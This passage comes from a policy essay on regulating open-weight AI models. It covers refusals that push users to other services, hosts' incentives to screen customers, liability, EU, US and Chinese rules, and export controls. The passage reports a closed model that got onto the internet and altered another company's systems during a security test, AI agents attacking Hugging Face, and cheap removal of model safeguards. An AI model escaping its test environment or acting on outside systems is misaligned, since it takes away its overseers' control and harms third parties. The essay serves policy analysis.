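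The data also cover only adults, while the laws aim to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, mostly because more of them used VPNs. Teenagers may also find ways around the controls. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them, so the effect on minors could be bigger or smaller than the 10% for adults.

### What carries over to AI

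| | Tornado Cash | Pornography sites | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stayed available | The code | Sites that ignored the law | The weights, and hosts that don't screen |
| Cost of another path | Less convenience, and legal risk for Americans | Nothing, or a few dollars a month for a VPN | Almost nothing for a small model, about $1,500 a day for Kimi K3 |
| Effect when other users leave | Less privacy for those who stay | None | None on the model |
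| Fall at the restricted service | 72% of weekly transactions | 54% of time on Pornhub | Not measured |
| Fall in the activity overall | Not measured | About 10% of time | Not measured |

Tornado Cash lost a larger share of its use than Pornhub did, and two of the likely reasons would not apply to a downloaded model. Americans who kept using Tornado Cash risked prosecution, whereas it is generally legal to move from a strict host to a lax one or to one's own computer. Tornado Cash also gave each user less privacy as others left, but a downloaded model works equally well however many people use it.

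Small open-weight models are more like the pornography sites. The alternatives are easy to find and cost almost nothing, so displacement of 80% or more seems likely. Moving to the largest models is harder than setting up a VPN, which takes a few minutes, because a model like Kimi K3 needs two servers and some expertise. Displacement to these models should therefore be lower, at least among people who can't find a host that will accept them.

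A control can be worth having even at 80% displacement. At the earlier figure of $10 to block an attacker, the host would spend $50 for each attack it prevents, far less than the target's $1,000 repair. But people who expect to make a fortune from an attack will probably try harder than people who want to watch a video, so their displacement rate could be well above 80%.

The behavior of the intermediaries should carry over more directly. Half of the time spent on pornography sites was on sites that never applied the law, which limited its effect even without users evading it. With Tornado Cash, a few willing builders were enough to keep transactions going through. A safety rule that only willing hosts follow is likely to have the same weakness.

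Researchers could study displacement in AI the way Brown and colleagues did, by following volunteers across many services and recording what they do after a refusal. This would work for students who want an essay written or people who want sexual images. It would reveal little about extortionists, who are unlikely to volunteer, or about anyone who moves to a model on their own machine.

### The record of harm

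If many dangerous users were switching to open-weight models, we should eventually see signs of it in the harm they cause. Fasano and colleagues warned in September 2026 that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Their head start ended when anyone could download a similar model.

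Lambert, who pointed out the lack of traced attacks in an early October post, also argued there that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. It would have caused more incidents, but Lambert thought the result would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Later that month, companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, and some people began to call it "Black October". Emergency response teams were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, reconsiders the argument in light of these events but does not tie any of them to an open-weight model. Many disclosures come from defenders who find a flaw before anyone exploits it, and cryptocurrency companies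 suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs. The post also describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser so that a website could take files from a visitor's computer. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, which is one reason a model's skill at finding flaws doesn't lead directly to harm.

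Bianco goes further than either side and states that state-backed hackers banned from closed services moved to self-hosted models. This would be the kind of displacement at issue, and it is plausible, but Bianco names no group and gives no number.

The lack of traced attacks proves less if attacks are hard to trace. Suppose criminals used GLM-5.3 in 20 serious attacks during its first five weeks, and each attack had a 2% chance that somebody would publicly identify the model. The chance that nobody identified it in any attack is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the chance of identification were 20% per attack, the chance that nobody identified it would be only about 1%.

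The real figure is probably closer to the lower one. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by its attacker, and its staff are experts on AI models. It still said in its disclosure that it did not know whether the attacker's agents ran on a closed or an open-weight model.

Lambert's argument is therefore strongest against predictions of disaster. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals "would be an actual disaster", and a collapse of public infrastructure would be obvious whichever model caused it. The argument is much weaker against Fasano and colleagues' narrower claim, because a moderate rise in successful attacks could easily go unattributed.

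Hugging Face learned which models had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward five days later. The agents had been running in OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI had records that no developer has for a downloaded model.

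## Would these firms enforce the rules, and can the law make them?

When an attacker rents an open-weight model, the host may be the only company that could record or stop the attack. Doing either costs money, and a host that refuses customers can lose their business to another host selling the same model.

### Two hosts with the same model

Suppose hosts A and B sell the same model to 500 customers each. Each customer pays $12 a month and costs $10 in computing, so each host earns $1,000 a month. Screening would cost $0.50 per customer. A host that screened would also refuse 20 customers, some of them attackers and the rest honest people it mistakes for attackers.

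If only A screens, the 20 customers it refuses move to B. A keeps 480 customers at a profit of $1.50 each and earns $720, while B earns $1,040. A loses $280 a month by screening, and the attackers still operate on B's servers.

A law that required both hosts to screen would raise their costs equally, so both could charge $12.50. If the remaining customers stayed, each host would earn $960.

| What the hosts do | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
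|---|---|---|
| Neither screens | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only A screens | $720 | $1,040 |
| The law makes both screen, and both charge $12.50 | $960 | $960 |
| Only A screens, and 190 of B's customers prefer a host that screens | $1,005 | $660 |

Real customers are slower to leave. If they react to prices as mildly as Demirer and colleagues estimated, A could screen alone, charge $12.50, lose about 20 more customers and still earn about $920. A host with loyal customers can afford some voluntary screening. The less loyal its customers are, the closer it comes to the $280 loss.

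Demand from business customers could also make screening pay, as the last row shows. Once A had attracted 190 of B's customers by screening, B would earn $720 if it screened too and $660 if it didn't. But A gains by screening first only if at least 187 of B's 500 customers care enough to switch. Companies mostly want protection for themselves, such as privacy and a chatbot that won't embarrass them, and a host can sell them that without checking whether its other customers are attacking other people.

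Hosts could agree to screen, but any host that stayed out would gain the customers the others refused. In the American securities industry, brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, an industry-funded regulator, so none can attract customers by ignoring its rules. According to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a similar body for AI that would give companies a large say in safety reviews. His proposal concerns testing models, but such a body could also set rules for hosts.

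Companies that sell chips and computing gain from volume, so they would lose little or nothing from screening. In the example, computing suppliers take in $10,000 a month if neither host screens. If both hosts screen, and all the money spent on screening goes to computing, suppliers take in $10,080, because screening brings in more than the 40 lost customers did. These companies have little reason to oppose screening, but a strong reason to oppose any rule that takes a popular model off the market.

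### Making hosts pay for the damage

The law could instead let hosts choose their own precautions and make them pay for harm they fail to prevent. Suppose attackers using B's service cause $100,000 of damage once every 20 months, and B has to pay whenever a victim traces an attack to it. If victims trace 2% of attacks, B can expect to pay $100 a month, which is less than the roughly $300 that screening would cost. If they trace 20%, B can expect to pay $1,000 a month, much more than the cost of screening.

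A host can make attacks harder to trace by keeping no logs, so liability could reward the hosts that know least about their customers. Liability also has little effect on a host with few assets. If B had only $10,000, it could pay no more than that before going bankrupt, and even if 20% of attacks were traced, it would expect to lose only $100 a month. A law could require hosts to keep records and carry insurance, but the records would take away privacy that honest customers want.

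*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that liability gives companies an incentive that technical safeguards alone do not, but does little about people who misuse models and don't run a business. Gomes cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as an example, since companies that deploy modified models can be liable under it. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury and damaged property, so a company whose network an attacker shut down could not claim under it. A victim would also have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if the model did what its user asked.

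### Four proposals

Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, would place duties on whoever controls each step. On dri.es, he compares AI to driving, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licenses, and bars in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Model developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and repositories for showing where files came from and that nobody had tampered with them.

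A host is like the bar in this comparison because it can see what a customer is doing and stop serving them. Buytaert's list of duties leaves hosts out, though adding them would be easy. The proposal has more trouble with the rare cases where a government wants to block a release. Buytaert would allow this only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. A single government could rarely meet the second condition while foreign labs publish similar models. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

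Stout would leave the weights alone and police the services through which people use models, because the operators of those services can see misuse. The main example of misuse is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese labs had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout also expects courts to uphold restrictions on services more readily than restrictions on files.

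Stout is probably right about the courts, but the example involves a company protecting its own product from being copied. Anthropic had a strong reason to stop those accounts, and the accounts still collected millions of exchanges. A company that hosts open-weight models has much less reason to act when its customers attack strangers. The law would therefore have to require hosts to police access to these models.

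In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models would be exempt. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the attackers.

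MacCarthy also wants the same tests for open-weight and closed models, and a ban on any model that fails. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the newer model skip testing because its weights would be public.

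Critics of this position suspect commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to withhold their weights, which is a reason to have someone independent design the tests. Exempting weaker models would protect most small developers.

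It is harder to decide what an open-weight model would have to do to pass. If testers leave its safeguards on, they are testing a version that a serious attacker would not use. If they remove the safeguards, the most capable models may all fail, which would turn mandatory testing into a ban on publishing them.

MacCarthy replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customization service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect that service and cancel a customer's version, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. Amodei would use the tests to determine whether open-weight models pose a greater risk, and hopes that new training methods will make them safer.

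Many companies oppose restrictions on open-weight models altogether. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories to Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed days after its release, but Anthropic did not. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help its investigation. They also argue that outsiders can find flaws in public weights and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

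Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses take years even in the best case.

The letter's signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, yet they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If modified versions are hard to trace, it may take a long time to show that one caused a particular harm, and by then the model will have spread.

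Nvidia, AMD and Amazon signed the letter, as did the hosts Together AI, Fireworks and Venice. In it, the signatories ask for more computing for startups and researchers, but the hosts do not promise to screen their customers.

### What the EU requires at each layer

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on their developers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that publishes a model under a truly open license does not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

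This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would exceed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the largest open-weight models probably exceed the threshold.

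Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Some duties are awkward for open-weight models because the developer can't see how people use them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore encourages these developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

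A developer can also put some safety rules in its license without losing the exemption for open models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines that allow reasonable limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Kimi K3's extra terms for large hosts are commercial, so they may not qualify as such limits.

People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, they only have to document what they changed. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modification, removing the safeguards, takes far less computing than this threshold. Most of the people who published the thousands of models without safeguards on Hugging Face therefore have no duties as developers under the Act.

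Hosts also seem to fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules apply to the company that first makes a model available in the EU, and a host that later offers the same unmodified model is usually not that company.

The Act is stricter with companies that build products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed to produce this material and systems that can foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, violations carry the Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

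A company that sells an image generator must comply with the ban even if someone else trained the model. All its competitors in the EU have the same duty, as in the example where the law makes both hosts screen. The ban probably does little to stop people from making such images at home with free software, and it is less clear how it applies to a file of weights alone, which is not a complete system.

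The Act also sets duties for companies that deploy AI for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. They deal mainly with harm to the people a system helps make decisions about, so they would not require a host to look for hackers.

### What the United States requires

The US government concentrates on closed models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary program for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two of Anthropic's models from public use. OpenAI then limited the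 launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it broadly after officials approved.

In August the White House told companies that its AI vetting program would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). Officials may review such models later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The exemption also covers Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Guancha. The government has not published the framework, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

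Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach by arguing that a formal regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed. Models do change quickly, but the program exempts models that nobody can withdraw, while testing those that a company still can.

Congress has not made this testing mandatory. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system on its own, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A new law might also violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. A rule about how hosts serve their customers would probably face fewer First Amendment objections, since it would not stop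 anyone from publishing a model. No federal rule currently requires hosts to screen requests for misuse.

### China's rules as a test

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public, whether they use open or closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous abilities.

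A company that offers a public chatbot in mainland China has the same duties whether it trained the model or downloaded it. It must stop illegal content and act against customers who use the service to break the law, for example by restricting or closing their accounts. The measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally or serve only customers abroad.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit discourages companies from refusing everything that looks risky, and a safety rule for hosts in other countries could include a similar limit.

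DeepSeek's R1 showed that controls on a developer's servers are lost when others run the weights. In January 2025 Wired compared R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on Together AI's servers in the United States and on one of the magazine's own computers. In the app, a filter removed some sensitive answers after the model had begun to write them. The other two versions had no such filter, because it ran on DeepSeek's servers. But they still avoided some political subjects or gave the Chinese government's view, which suggests that the model had been trained to do so.

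*R1dacted*, another 2025 study, tested R1 on political questions that other models answered and found that it refused many of them. The controls in the weights did not last in every version either. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of the model. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 answered questions on subjects censored in China and reasoned about as well as the original.

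Chinese law therefore controlled DeepSeek's service in China, but abroad only the controls stored in the weights remained, and only until someone removed them. Safety controls might last longer than political ones. Perplexity's customers wanted uncensored answers, and removing the censorship was legal and brought good publicity. An ordinary host would gain much less from helping customers build weapons. A control that many customers dislike, such as a filter that keeps blocking legitimate security work, is more like R1's censorship.

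China could also restrict the weights themselves. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) described reports in July that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. Uren thought the government would not let firms keep releasing increasingly dangerous models for long. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Which layers can move to another country

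A government can regulate a company only if the company has something within its reach, such as staff, property, a license or customers.

| Layer | What ties it to a country | How users or companies can move |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, once people have copies | Download them from any other country |
| Harness | Nothing, if it runs on the user's computer | Install another one |
| Repository | Its company and servers | Use a repository elsewhere, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China |
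| Host | Its company, data centers and customers | Buy from a host abroad |
| Chips | The factories and companies that make them | Rent them abroad, smuggle them or use another country's chips |
| Bank or DNA company | Its license, local customers or physical deliveries | Use a foreign supplier, if it can pay or deliver locally |

Banks are among the hardest of these firms to replace with a foreign service. A thief who wants money from a British account has to deal with the bank that holds it, and that bank must follow British rules even if the agent asking for the transfer runs in another country. A host has no comparable tie to the victim, so an attacker can rent a model in one country and use it against a company in another.

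American law can reach data centers abroad through the chips they use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that overseas data centers serving such companies must identify their end users.

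The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing in other countries, not to detect hackers. But the United States could use the same method for safety by allowing chip sales only to data centers that check their customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, as long as they apply at the right points. Foreign hosts that need new American chips are a promising place to apply them.

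Some of those hosts would find other chips, such as Huawei's or smuggled ones. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. A rule on new sales also doesn't cover chips that hosts already own.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar ones. The argument also applies to hosts if a foreign host will accept the customers that American hosts refuse.

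Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which also threaten China. MacCarthy would add a commercial incentive by requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules. Moonshot would have much to lose by refusing, because it wants a share of American cloud providers' revenue, but the rule would put little pressure on a lab that publishes its weights and seeks no American revenue.
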